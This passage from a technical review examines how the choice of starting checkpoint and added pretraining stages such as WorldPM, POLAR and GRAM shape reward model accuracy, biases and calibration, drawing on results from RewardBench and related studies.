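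In both studies, the pretrained-only checkpoint was a worse start than any later one. Malik and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5 7B, where starting from the pretrained-only version gave a score of 68.2 and starting from the Instruct version gave 73.3. In Ahrabian and colleagues' regression models, SFT added 11.3 points, nearly all on safety questions and the harder chat questions. Ordinary chat questions were too easy to show much difference, since even the model trained from the pretrained-only checkpoint scored 93.9 on them.

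The studies found different effects from the training stages after SFT. In the first study, DPO and reinforcement learning lowered scores by 4.0 points with ratings and 3.3 with comparisons. In the second, they made almost no difference.

The name of a training stage is a poor predictor of how well a checkpoint works as a starting point. The Instruct model also went through preference tuning, yet it was the best start in the family in two of the three columns. Hermes 3, another model built on Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and DPO, reached 81.1 with ratings, but it scored 5 points lower on reasoning questions than the pretrained-only model. These checkpoints differ in their example responses, comparisons, amount of training and settings all at once. Only comparisons among the three Tülu versions isolate the effect of adding a single stage.

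### Skills that carry over by domain

Malik and colleagues argue that a checkpoint's strengths carry over to the reward model built on it. Little of this shows in the overall scores, so the next table splits their results by category. Precise instructions are requests such as answering without the letter "u". The Focus category tests whether a model prefers answers that stay on topic.

| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus |
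|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained-only | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained-only | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
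| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

The overall scores also include the Ties category, which accounts for nearly half of Llama Instruct's lead over the pretrained-only model. Without it, Llama Instruct would average 72.1 and Qwen Instruct 70.4, reversing their order.

Skill carries over from the starting model to the reward model most clearly in mathematics. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and the reward model built on Qwen Instruct scored 71.6, higher than reward models built on 70-billion-parameter Llama and Tülu checkpoints. The pretrained-only Qwen model already led its Llama counterpart by 7 points, so much of the advantage probably comes from pretraining. However, the category has only 183 prompts, so Qwen Instruct's 9.9-point lead over Llama Instruct amounts to 18 prompts.

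The lead also depends on the preference data. When Malik and colleagues trained on the Skywork pairs alone, it was 4.9 points, and on the Tülu pairs alone it was 0.6. The small lead on the Tülu pairs may result from longer training. The reward model built on Qwen scored 70.5 in mathematics after one pass over those pairs, 64.5 after two and 61.2 after three. With the same settings, the one built on the Tülu SFT model stayed between 60.1 and 62.3. Qwen's advantage therefore fell from 8.2 points after one pass to 1.1 after three, which is what would happen if the preference data gradually replaced an inherited skill.

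The evidence on safety is weaker. Malik and colleagues point out that the Tülu model itself becomes less safe after SFT, and that the reward models' safety score falls too, from 89.8 to about 86. But the score fell only when they trained on both datasets. Between the SFT checkpoint and the final one, it rose slightly with the Tülu pairs alone (81.1 to 81.8) and also rose with the Skywork pairs alone (88.0 to 89.3). Changing the training settings can also shift the score by almost as much as the 3.4-point fall. Reward models built on the SFT checkpoint scored 91.1 after one pass over the Skywork pairs and 88.0 after two.

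### Whether preference tuning makes a worse starting checkpoint

Much of the disagreement about the stages after SFT seems to come from differences between the benchmarks. Malik and colleagues also ran some of their reward models on the original RewardBench, where the one built on the Tülu SFT checkpoint scored 85.9 and two built on the final Tülu checkpoint scored 83.7 and 81.6. So the SFT start was still ahead on the benchmark that Ahrabian and colleagues used, even with 35 times as much training data as HelpSteer2 contains. On RewardBench 2, the model built on the SFT checkpoint scored about 68, and the other two scored about 69 and 65.

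The benchmarks may disagree because each averages a different mix of categories. With both preference datasets, reward models trained from the final Tülu checkpoint scored lower than those trained from the SFT checkpoint on Safety and Focus, which Malik and colleagues designed as improved versions of categories in the original RewardBench. They scored higher on Factuality, precise instructions and Ties, which the original doesn't have. The original also includes many coding questions, while RewardBench 2 has no category for code. In Ahrabian and colleagues' regression models, nearly half of the drop in score after SFT came from reasoning questions, 69% of which test code. They found this surprising because Tülu's last stage rewards correct answers in mathematics. Later tuning may therefore help with some kinds of judgement and hurt with others.

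The loss function can't explain the disagreement, since Ahrabian and colleagues found a decline with both of theirs. The amount of data might contribute. On RewardBench 2, the order of the Tülu starts changed with the dataset:

| Preference pairs | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 80,000 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Tülu, 270,000 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
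| Both, 350,000 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 |

The SFT start scored 1.5 points higher with the smallest dataset, 1.0 higher with the next, and 0.5 lower with the two combined. This would be expected if more data makes the start matter less, but the datasets also differ in content. The differences are also hardly larger than chance variation. In two cases where Malik and colleagues list a pair of runs with identical settings, the scores differ by about one point (60.0 and 59.1, 72.9 and 71.9). Settling a difference this small would require an average over several seeds for each checkpoint, which neither study reports.

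Tuning is a larger source of uncertainty. Training from the SFT checkpoint on the Tülu pairs alone, with nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes, gave scores from 49.8 to 63.5, a wider range than the gap between any two starting checkpoints in the study. Malik and colleagues report the best run for each combination of checkpoint and data, and they did most of their tuning on the SFT checkpoint. The best of many runs usually owes something to luck, so the extra tuning should have favoured SFT, and the later Tülu checkpoints may be slightly better starting points on RewardBench 2 than the table suggests. Ahrabian and colleagues tried the same learning rates for every checkpoint and chose among them on separate validation data, which is fairer, but their dataset was small. With the Bradley–Terry loss, their reward model from the Tülu SFT checkpoint scored 62.1 on RewardBench,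 24 points below Malik and colleagues' model from the same checkpoint.

### Whether more preference data dilutes the start

The gap between the pretrained-only Llama model and the Tülu SFT model was 11.3 points with about 10,000 rated pairs and 3.3 points with about 350,000 comparisons. A natural explanation is that preference data gradually replace what the checkpoint supplied, which also fits the InstructGPT result and the shrinking of Qwen's lead in mathematics. But the two gaps come from different benchmarks and losses, and neither study tested this explanation. A direct test would train from both checkpoints on growing samples of one dataset, with several seeds, and use a single benchmark. Christian and colleagues ran a similar test for values and found that more data shrinks the inherited gap but does not always remove it.

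*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers a test at a far larger scale. Its reward models come from Llama 3 Instruct and Qwen3 checkpoints of several sizes, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 26 million pairs, most of which language models and earlier reward models had labelled or filtered. Their scores on RewardBench 2 were:

| Llama checkpoint | Overall | Maths | Qwen3 checkpoint | Overall | Maths |
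|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 64.3 | 59.6 | 1.7B | 68.3 | 72.7 |
| 3B | 74.7 | 69.4 | 4B | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| 8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 8B | 78.2 | 77.0 |

After training on 26 million pairs, the two 8B models still differed by 5.9 points overall and by 17 on precise instructions, which suggests that data doesn't simply erase the effect of the starting checkpoint. On the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style, the Llama-based model scored 86.5 and the Qwen-based one 70.1. Malik and colleagues, who used about 350,000 pairs, had found a gap of only half a point between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The two studies used different generations of Qwen, so the larger gap doesn't show that more data makes the starting checkpoint matter more. The data may also favour one family, because a reward model helped choose which pairs to keep,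 and pairs selected this way may suit checkpoints similar to the one that model was built on.

In mathematics, the result depends on model size. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 71.6, 12 points more than the Llama model with twice as many parameters, although it was 3 points behind overall. At 8 billion parameters, the advantage was gone. Small models may lack the capacity to learn to judge mathematics from comparisons alone, and so may depend more on pretraining. The small Llama checkpoints may also just be unusually weak at mathematics. In either case, training on a very large preference dataset did not remove a difference that already existed between the small checkpoints.

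### Reasoning models and other recent checkpoints

Developers now train many checkpoints with long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code before releasing them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, compares such a checkpoint with an older one. The researchers trained reward models on 82,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. Starting from Qwen2.5 14B Instruct gave a score of 93.2. Starting from Qwen3 14B, which can write out its reasoning before answering or answer directly, gave 91.7 in its direct mode and 46.4 in its reasoning mode.

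Random guessing would score about 50, so the low score can't reflect what Qwen3 knows. A reward model reads a response and writes nothing, so the choice of mode probably changes little more than the markers around the text. The researchers suspected that their preference data, which they also used for ordinary models, didn't suit the reasoning mode. A comparison of checkpoints can therefore become a comparison of formats, and a team that tried only the reasoning mode might have concluded that Qwen3 is useless as a starting point.

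The remaining gap of 1.5 points is harder to interpret. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that Qwen3's training favoured reasoning over general human preferences. Yet in direct mode, the reward model built on Qwen3 was about 2 points worse on reasoning questions too, and slightly better on the harder chat questions. The two generations also differ in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. By comparison, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters within Qwen2.5 added 3.2 points.

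*PrivacyAlign* (2026) compares newer checkpoints on a narrow task, predicting which of two responses people would prefer on privacy grounds. It uses generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of producing a score from a reward head. Before training, the checkpoints were right on 43% to 52% of pairs, and training added 29 to 34 percentage points in every model family. The best result, 83%, came from Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. The test had 200 pairs, so that score has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the order of the leading checkpoints could easily change on another test. The similar gains are more informative, since they suggest that most of the improvement came from the preference data, whichever checkpoint was trained.

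Accuracy is also little guide to which mistakes a reward model makes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for particular biases. Three were from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series and differ only in their starting checkpoint. The researchers paired wrong answers to school mathematics questions with correct answers of about 170 words, and with the same correct answers padded to about 480 words. All five models had a length bias, but its strength and direction varied. An older model built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes below a wrong answer. This reversal probably has more to do with data than with checkpoints, because the older model also had different preference data, and Fein and colleagues think that efforts to remove the usual length bias from newer datasets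 overcorrected. All five models, whatever their starting checkpoint, also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an admission of doubt.

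## Training stages added before human preference data

The developers of Llama and Qwen trained their checkpoints mainly to chat, and a reward model built on one of them inherits the effects of that training. Some teams instead add a training stage solely to prepare a model for preference learning. They can also train a second reward model without that stage, keeping everything else the same, which isolates the effect of earlier training better than comparing released checkpoints does.

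Human comparisons are expensive, so the added stages use cheaper data. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced preference model pretraining, which uses comparisons drawn from votes and edits on public websites. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the idea with more data and newer models. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes POLAR, which needs no votes and trains a model to tell whether two responses came from the same language model. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write pairs of responses before it learns to judge them.

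| Stage | Training data | What the model learns to do | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model pretraining | 8.3 million pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia | Recognise the more popular or the undamaged text | 13 million to 52 billion |
| WorldPM | 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers | Score the answer with more votes higher | 1.5 to 72 billion |
| POLAR | Up to 3.6 trillion tokens written by 184 language models | Recognise responses from the same model | 1.8 and 7 billion |
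| GRAM | 400,000 pairs of responses without their labels | Write both responses | 3 and 8 billion |

### Votes and edits as preference data

About 70% of Askell and colleagues' data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They gave each answer a score of $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to a whole number, and added 1 if the questioner had accepted it. They then paired answers to the same question that had different scores. An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and one with 60 scores 6, so the second counts as better. Answers with 50 and 60 upvotes both score 6, so they form a pair only if the questioner accepted one of them.

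Each Reddit pair consisted of two comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better. The researchers picked communities they considered high in quality, on subjects from history to personal finance. For Wikipedia, they used edits that reverted suspected vandalism and counted the restored text as better than the text it replaced.

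After one pass over these pairs, they trained on the smaller target dataset at a tenth of the learning rate. Bai and colleagues used the same three sources and two learning rates for their helpfulness and harmlessness reward models. Training with smaller steps on a smaller dataset probably keeps the final model closer to what it learned from the votes.

### Gains by dataset size and model size

Askell and colleagues tested the stage on seven target datasets. One contained human rankings of summaries, one tested choosing the most sensible continuation of a description, and five contained ethical questions. Only the summary rankings closely resemble ordinary preference data.

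With 500 pairs from the target dataset, the stage clearly raised average accuracy in models with more than about a billion parameters, but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but by less. In the classifier experiments, too, the starting point mattered most when target data were scarce. Because the benefit depended on model size, small-scale tests could mislead, and a team that tried the stage only on a 200-million-parameter model might have dropped it.

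The gains also depended on the loss. Askell and colleagues compared the usual comparison loss, a text loss that trains the model to imitate the better text in each pair, and the sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The text loss alone made little difference. The comparison loss alone helped when target data were very scarce, but with more data the model did worse than one that had skipped the stage. Only the sum of the two losses helped consistently. Askell and colleagues suspect that comparisons alone teach a model to rely on trivial features, such as length or the frequency of certain words, and that the text loss makes it use more meaningful ones. They did not test this directly, but Yang and colleagues later found that a similar text loss helps during preference learning itself.

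### Ranked and binary pretraining data

Askell and colleagues did not train on the popularity pairs in their original form, which they call ranked data. If answer A had beaten answer B, they made two new comparisons by putting a label in front of each text:

- A with the label "good" should score higher than A with the label "bad".
- B with the label "bad" should score higher than B with the label "good".

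This "binary data" trains the model to recognise whether a label fits a text, without directly requiring it to score A higher than B.

Binary pretraining worked better than ranked pretraining, even though the model later has to rank responses. On average, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with binary pretraining when the target dataset had 500 pairs, and about 2 points higher when it had 5,000. Results for individual datasets varied widely.

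Askell and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns a detailed order from ranked data, and if the target data require a different order, it has to unlearn the old one first. Sorting data only into good and bad is less detailed, so the model has less to unlearn.

To test this, the researchers put 676 meaningless two-letter codes in a random order, which they treated as the true order, and trained models to score earlier codes higher. Some models had first trained on a version of that order made by swapping random pairs of codes 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. The more swaps there were, the more data a model later needed to learn the true order, and with enough swaps it did worse than a model with no earlier training. First training a model only to sort codes into the top and bottom halves of the true order worked about as well as training it on the order with 40 swaps.

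The symbols have no features in common, so a model can only memorise their order. Real responses share features such as accuracy and length, and a model can carry a useful feature from one dataset to the other even if the two rank many responses differently. The experiment therefore shows that an inherited order can do harm, but not how often votes and human preferences conflict badly enough for that to happen.

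### What votes and edits teach a model to reward

A vote on a public forum differs from a labeller's choice between two responses. Voters choose which questions to read and see earlier votes, and early answers have more time to collect votes. Reddit users may also reward a joke. Wikipedia's reverted edits mostly teach a model to tell ordinary text from damaged text, which is useful but does little to help it judge which of two competent answers is more helpful.

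Wang and colleagues compared three forums by training Qwen2.5 7B on 800,000 pairs from each and testing it without further preference learning. The last column is for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from two chat models.

| Training source | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 55.1 |
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
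| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 62.9 |

Reddit votes barely helped predict how people choose between chat models, a task where guessing would score 50%. Votes on mathematics answers did as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange, even on general conversation. Wang and colleagues conclude that general preferences carry over between subjects. A narrower interpretation is that mathematics voters reward correct, complete explanations, which also win most comparisons in the benchmarks.

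A model trained on votes also learns to favour length. In the WorldPM data, the more popular answer was more often the longer one. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Its choices followed length more closely than the voters' did. As training continued, its accuracy stayed about the same on pairs the longer answer had won and rose steadily on pairs the shorter one had won.

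The two-feature example predicts this pattern, since only pairs in which the preferred response is shorter push the model to use something other than length. Larger models and longer training reduced the excess reliance on length and Markdown formatting. When WorldPM models picked the best of 256 responses, those that had trained longer picked shorter responses. A brief stage of vote training may therefore produce a starting checkpoint with a stronger length bias than a long stage would.

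Askell and colleagues also tested a variation that may introduce another bias. They kept the popular Reddit comments but replaced each unpopular one with an imitation written by a language model. This version transferred much better to the continuation task and somewhat better to summaries, with mixed results on ethics. In the continuation task, language models wrote all the wrong answers, so a model could score well by recognising machine-written text. That skill would be of little use in a chat reward model, which usually compares responses that were all written by language models. The reward model might also penalise an accurate answer for sounding artificial.

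### Where more votes helped WorldPM and where they did not

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on all 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on three groups of tests.

On tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as fluent answers that were off topic or contained a factual error, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. Model size mattered more on questions with a checkable answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on a coding test and an instruction-following test, but got worse on harder coding and science tests. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

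The third group measured agreement with subjective judgements by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4. Here more data did not help at any model size, and the loss soon levelled off or rose.

Wang and colleagues suspected that style was partly responsible, since some judges like long, heavily formatted answers and WorldPM was becoming less attracted to them. To check, they combined the gap in scores with the difference in style:

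$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

$D$ is the gap between the model's two scores, and $Z$ lists the differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were chosen to fit the judges' choices as closely as possible, so each model got the style correction that suited it best. With this correction, the largest model did better than the middle one on the human judgements, but still slightly worse on GPT-4's. More training data still brought no improvement.

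Over-confidence alone can't explain this, because fitting $\alpha$ rescales the score gaps and removes most of the over-confidence. Other differences between Stack Exchange voters and the judges, beyond length and formatting, may account for the rest.

### What remains of WorldPM after preference learning

Wang and colleagues next trained reward models on three preference datasets of very different sizes, both with WorldPM as the starting checkpoint and without the added stage. They ran 18 reward model tests on each model. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, and how many of the 18 scores fell.

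| Preference dataset | Pairs | 7B, average change | 7B, scores that fell | 72B, average change | 72B, scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | +2.6 | 3 | +3.3 | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | +1.2 | 4 | +1.4 | 5 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | +1.3 | 1 | +0.3 | 7 |

With 7,000 preference pairs, the stage helped both models, and some gains were large: the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy at recognising correct code rose from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 pairs, the large model gained almost nothing on average. This supports the idea that more preference data weaken the starting checkpoint's influence, though the smaller model gained about as much from the stage with 800,000 pairs as with 100,000. The datasets also differ in content and quality, so size may not be the only reason for the trend. Many of the changes are below one point and could easily be due to chance.

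Preference learning can also erase what the added stage taught. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM found factual errors in RM-Bench's chat questions about 90% of the time. After fine-tuning on any of the three datasets, its accuracy was between 79% and 85%, within about a point of the 72-billion-parameter models that had skipped the stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple features are easier to disrupt. A starting checkpoint's own test scores are an unreliable way to judge it, because the finished reward model may not keep them.

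The stage had mixed effects on safety. It lowered the smaller model's score on RewardBench's safety questions from 91.8 to 89.5 with UltraFeedback, but raised it from 90.7 to 94.5 with HelpSteer2. Stack Exchange voters seldom have to choose between a refusal and a dangerous answer, so their votes may prepare a model poorly for that choice.

The stage also helped in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on private preference data, only one of which started from WorldPM, and optimised a 32-billion-parameter policy against each. The policy trained against the WorldPM version scored higher on all five of their private tests, with gains from 1.1 points on open questions to 7.9 on code. Those tests follow the method of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where a language model judges the responses, so they may miss faults that the judge shares with the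 reward model.

WorldPM's success with the Bradley–Terry loss is hard to reconcile with Askell and colleagues' finding that training on comparisons alone transfers badly. More data may partly explain the difference, since WorldPM relied less on response length as training continued. Askell and colleagues illustrate the poor transfer with Reddit, their smallest data source, but they saw the same pattern with the others. Training WorldPM with and without the text loss would be a direct test.

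### POLAR and recognising the author of a response

Votes measure quality, if imperfectly. POLAR's added stage does not measure quality at all. Dou and colleagues took the beginnings of ordinary documents and had language models continue them. For each beginning, one model wrote two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another model wrote a third, $b$. The reward model sees two continuations at a time and trains with the loss

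$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is low if the pair by one author scores higher than the mixed pair. The authors came from a pool of 184 models, which included 78 checkpoints saved during one model's pretraining, so some of the differences must have been subtle.

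The reasoning is that reinforcement learning moves a policy from its present behaviour towards better behaviour, so a reward model that can measure how far apart two policies are could guide that movement, whatever the better behaviour is. After this stage, Dou and colleagues had people rank three responses to each of 150,000 prompts, and trained the model to score the second-best response as closer to the best one than the worst response is. POLAR therefore needs a good reference response for every prompt it is used on.

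The reference alone could explain the method's success, so the researchers removed the reference and the added stage separately. They measured each reward model's accuracy on human preferences, then optimised a policy against it and measured the policy's average score on 20 benchmarks. The policy averaged 56.5 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Policy score, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy score, 7B |
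|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 74.0 | 62.6 | 76.3 | 63.2 |
| Without the added stage | 72.6 | 59.5 | 76.5 | 60.8 |
| Without the stage or references | 63.3 | 57.6 | 70.8 | 59.7 |

The reference accounted for most of the difference in preference accuracy, and the added stage barely changed the larger model's accuracy. But when that model was used in reinforcement learning, the stage raised the policy's gain from 4.3 points to 6.7. Testing only accuracy would have missed this benefit of the 3.6 trillion tokens of extra training. Malik and colleagues also found that accuracy can be a poor guide to reinforcement learning results, but they compared reward models that differed in several ways, whereas the main change here was the added stage.

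The policy in this experiment may have suited POLAR unusually well. It was InternLM3-8B-Instruct, and the 78 pretraining checkpoints in the pool came from InternLM3-8B, so the reward model had already been trained on a great deal of text from closely related models. POLAR also did well with Llama and Qwen policies, but the pool included those families too. Testing a policy from a model family outside the pool would show how far the benefit extends.

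The stage also takes a lot of computation. For the larger model, it ran on 912 GPUs for 175 hours and used about 20,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning that followed.

A model trained to recognise authors may learn to reward answers that resemble the reference in style as well as content. In an example from Dou and colleagues, the prompt asks how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a short sentence with the correct answer, three. A short rewording of the reference scores −1.3, a correct answer that first spells out the word scores −6.5, and a short wrong answer scores −9.5. Both correct answers outscore the wrong one, but the longer one scores closer to the wrong answer than to the short correct answer.

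In another example, the task is to summarise the novel *Dune* in one witty sentence. POLAR gives −6.9 to a witty, accurate summary worded quite differently from the reference, −7.7 to a near-copy of the reference that replaces the sandworms with dark wizards, and −8.6 to an accurate summary that isn't witty. POLAR therefore responds to more than shared wording. But a policy trained this way can still earn more reward by copying the style of its references, which in these experiments came from four strong language models. If those models share a bias, POLAR could pass it on to the policy even if neither POLAR's starting checkpoint nor its human rankings contained it.

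The references don't fully explain the policy's improvement. When Dou and colleagues trained the same policy to imitate the references directly with SFT, its average stayed at 56.4.

### GRAM and writing responses before judging them

GRAM is a generative reward model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the token "A" or "B" for the better one. Before it learns to do this, Wang and colleagues train it to write both responses:

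$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y_a \mid x) - \log \pi(y_b \mid x, y_a)$$

The first term is much like SFT on a single response. The second trains the model to predict another response to the same prompt given the first response, so the model has to learn how the two relate. Neither term depends on which response is better.

With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base model, GRAM averaged 85.1 on RewardBench. The score was 3.9 points lower without the added stage and 1.9 points lower when the researchers kept the stage but dropped the second term, so practice on single responses gave about half the benefit. In most of the experiments, the added stage used the same 400,000 response pairs that the model was later trained on with labels, so the gain there came from using the same text in an additional way.

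GRAM also seems more robust to optimisation. The researchers sampled up to 244 responses per prompt and checked each reward model's choice with a separate model trained on other preference data. Beyond about 54 responses, the other reward models' choices began to get worse, but GRAM's did not. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained against GRAM beat a reference model's responses 12.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the next-best reward model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the added stage, because GRAM also used a modified loss.

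### Domain training and customised reward models

GRAM's developers also tested how much the subject of the added stage matters. They trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs and then on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, and measured accuracy on summaries:

| Data in the added stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| No added stage | 56.5 |
| General responses, with summaries removed | 67.4 |
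| General responses, including summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Data on other subjects gave 10.9 of the 18.2 points that the best version gained. Matching the subject helped too, but mismatched data did no harm, unlike in some of the classifier experiments. One reason may be that GRAM's stage trains a language model to write text, which is close to its original training, whereas a new classification task can change its features in other ways.

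A model can also train on general preferences first and then on those of a particular group or task. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (2023) proposed such a scheme for customised reward models. GRAM's results show that the last step may need few labels. After general preference training, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy with 3,000 comparisons of summaries, while a reward model trained on all 92,000 reached 77.8%.

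Customising a reward model could weaken its general judgement. Wang and colleagues tested the customised models only on their new tasks, so their results don't show whether a model adapted to summaries still judges other responses well. The loss of WorldPM's ability to find factual errors suggests that it might not. Mixing in the original pretraining task prevented most of the damage from QQP training in the multilingual classifier, so mixing some general comparisons into the last step would be a natural precaution.

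Developers have trained some reward models on a subject before training them to check reasoning about it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI trained its models on extra mathematics text before training them to judge solutions. *RM-R1* (2025) similarly adds a stage for generative reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. It first trains the model to imitate reasoning from stronger models, then uses reinforcement learning to improve its judgements.

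A reasoning stage can help by improving what the model knows about a subject or by teaching it a useful format for its judgements. Separating these effects would require a control model that learns the same format from examples containing little new reasoning. The low score of Qwen3's reasoning mode in NVIDIA's experiment shows how much the format alone can matter. A model that imitates another model's written judgements may also copy that model's biases along with its reasoning.

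### Calibration and bias after an added stage

The ablations measure accuracy, and some also measure the results of reinforcement learning, but they give much less evidence about calibration and bias. Askell and colleagues found that reward models trained on Stack Exchange votes and then on summaries were well calibrated on summaries, except for the smallest model. They did not plot calibration curves for models trained without the votes, so their results don't show how the votes affected calibration.

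Bai and colleagues' test for gender bias also cannot show whether training on votes and edits affected the result, because all their reward models had that training. Their check for over-optimisation compares two reward models, so it would miss any fault that both had learned from the votes and edits.

GRAM's modified loss should directly affect its calibration. The loss uses label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a 10% chance of being wrong. If people prefer response A 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model predicts

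$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

and even if everyone prefers A, the best prediction is 0.9. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore be under-confident. In practice, large models tend to overfit and become over-confident, so smoothing could also improve calibration. Wang and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing by accuracy, which does not settle the matter.

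Added stages might also provide variety for an ensemble. Askell and colleagues combined two summary reward models, one first trained on Reddit and the other on Stack Exchange, and accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point. But accuracy may be the wrong test, since Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, whose members were pretrained with different seeds, were most useful when a policy optimised strongly against small reward models. Training on different forum data would also take far less compute than repeating pretraining. An experiment that optimised a policy against an ensemble trained this way would show whether its members' mistakes differ enough for the ensemble to help.

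## Value biases inherited from the base model

Preference data probably contain little about questions with no right answer, such as whether freedom matters more than love, so the starting checkpoint can have more influence on how a reward model scores the answers. Christian and colleagues looked for this influence by measuring which values public reward models favour, checking for the same leanings in the language models they were built on, and training their own reward models to see how the leanings change.

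### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the audit, exhaustive token search. A reward model can score any text, so if a prompt asks for a one-word answer, a researcher can score every token in the model's vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2) and sort the results. This is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers. The researchers applied the method to ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3.

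The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" comes from two of these models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, but gave "LOVE" 3.25. Its scores ran down to about −11.4, so the two models differ less than their top answers suggest. Both are Generalizable Reward Models, which are trained with an extra text loss that helps preserve the checkpoint's internal states, so they may inherit more from it than ordinary reward models do.

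To see what made reward models similar, the researchers correlated the token rankings of every pair of models. On its own, sharing a base model explained 27% of the variation in these correlations. When they added developer, size and leaderboard position, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all the explained variation, and the effect of the base model was no longer statistically clear. A simpler analysis with only base model and leaderboard position kept both, but the coefficient was 0.05 for base model and 0.69 for leaderboard position.

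Ten models are too few to separate these factors well. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked in the top five, while the Llama-based ones had 3 or 8 billion and ranked between 10th and 20th.

### Words of agency and communion

Christian and colleagues used two concepts from psychology in their larger audit. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists have compiled and validated a dictionary of words for both concepts. The researchers had the same ten reward models score 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the greatest or best thing, in various wordings, and half for the worst. They used only dictionary words in this part of the study because scoring the whole vocabulary on 54 prompts would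 have taken too much computation.

On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that scored agency words highly regardless of the question would also have ranked them highly as the worst thing.

The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43, measured by Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. At that size, the two groups overlap a great deal. If the results in both groups followed a bell curve, a random result from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

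The bias is also relative. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 2.33 agency words but still more communion words, at 3.67. The contrast can disappear when the models are asked a different question. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues asked for the greatest "thing, person, or concept" and had the models score about 7,500 items from Wikipedia. "Unconditional love" came first for five of the ten models, and at least three of those five were built on Llama.

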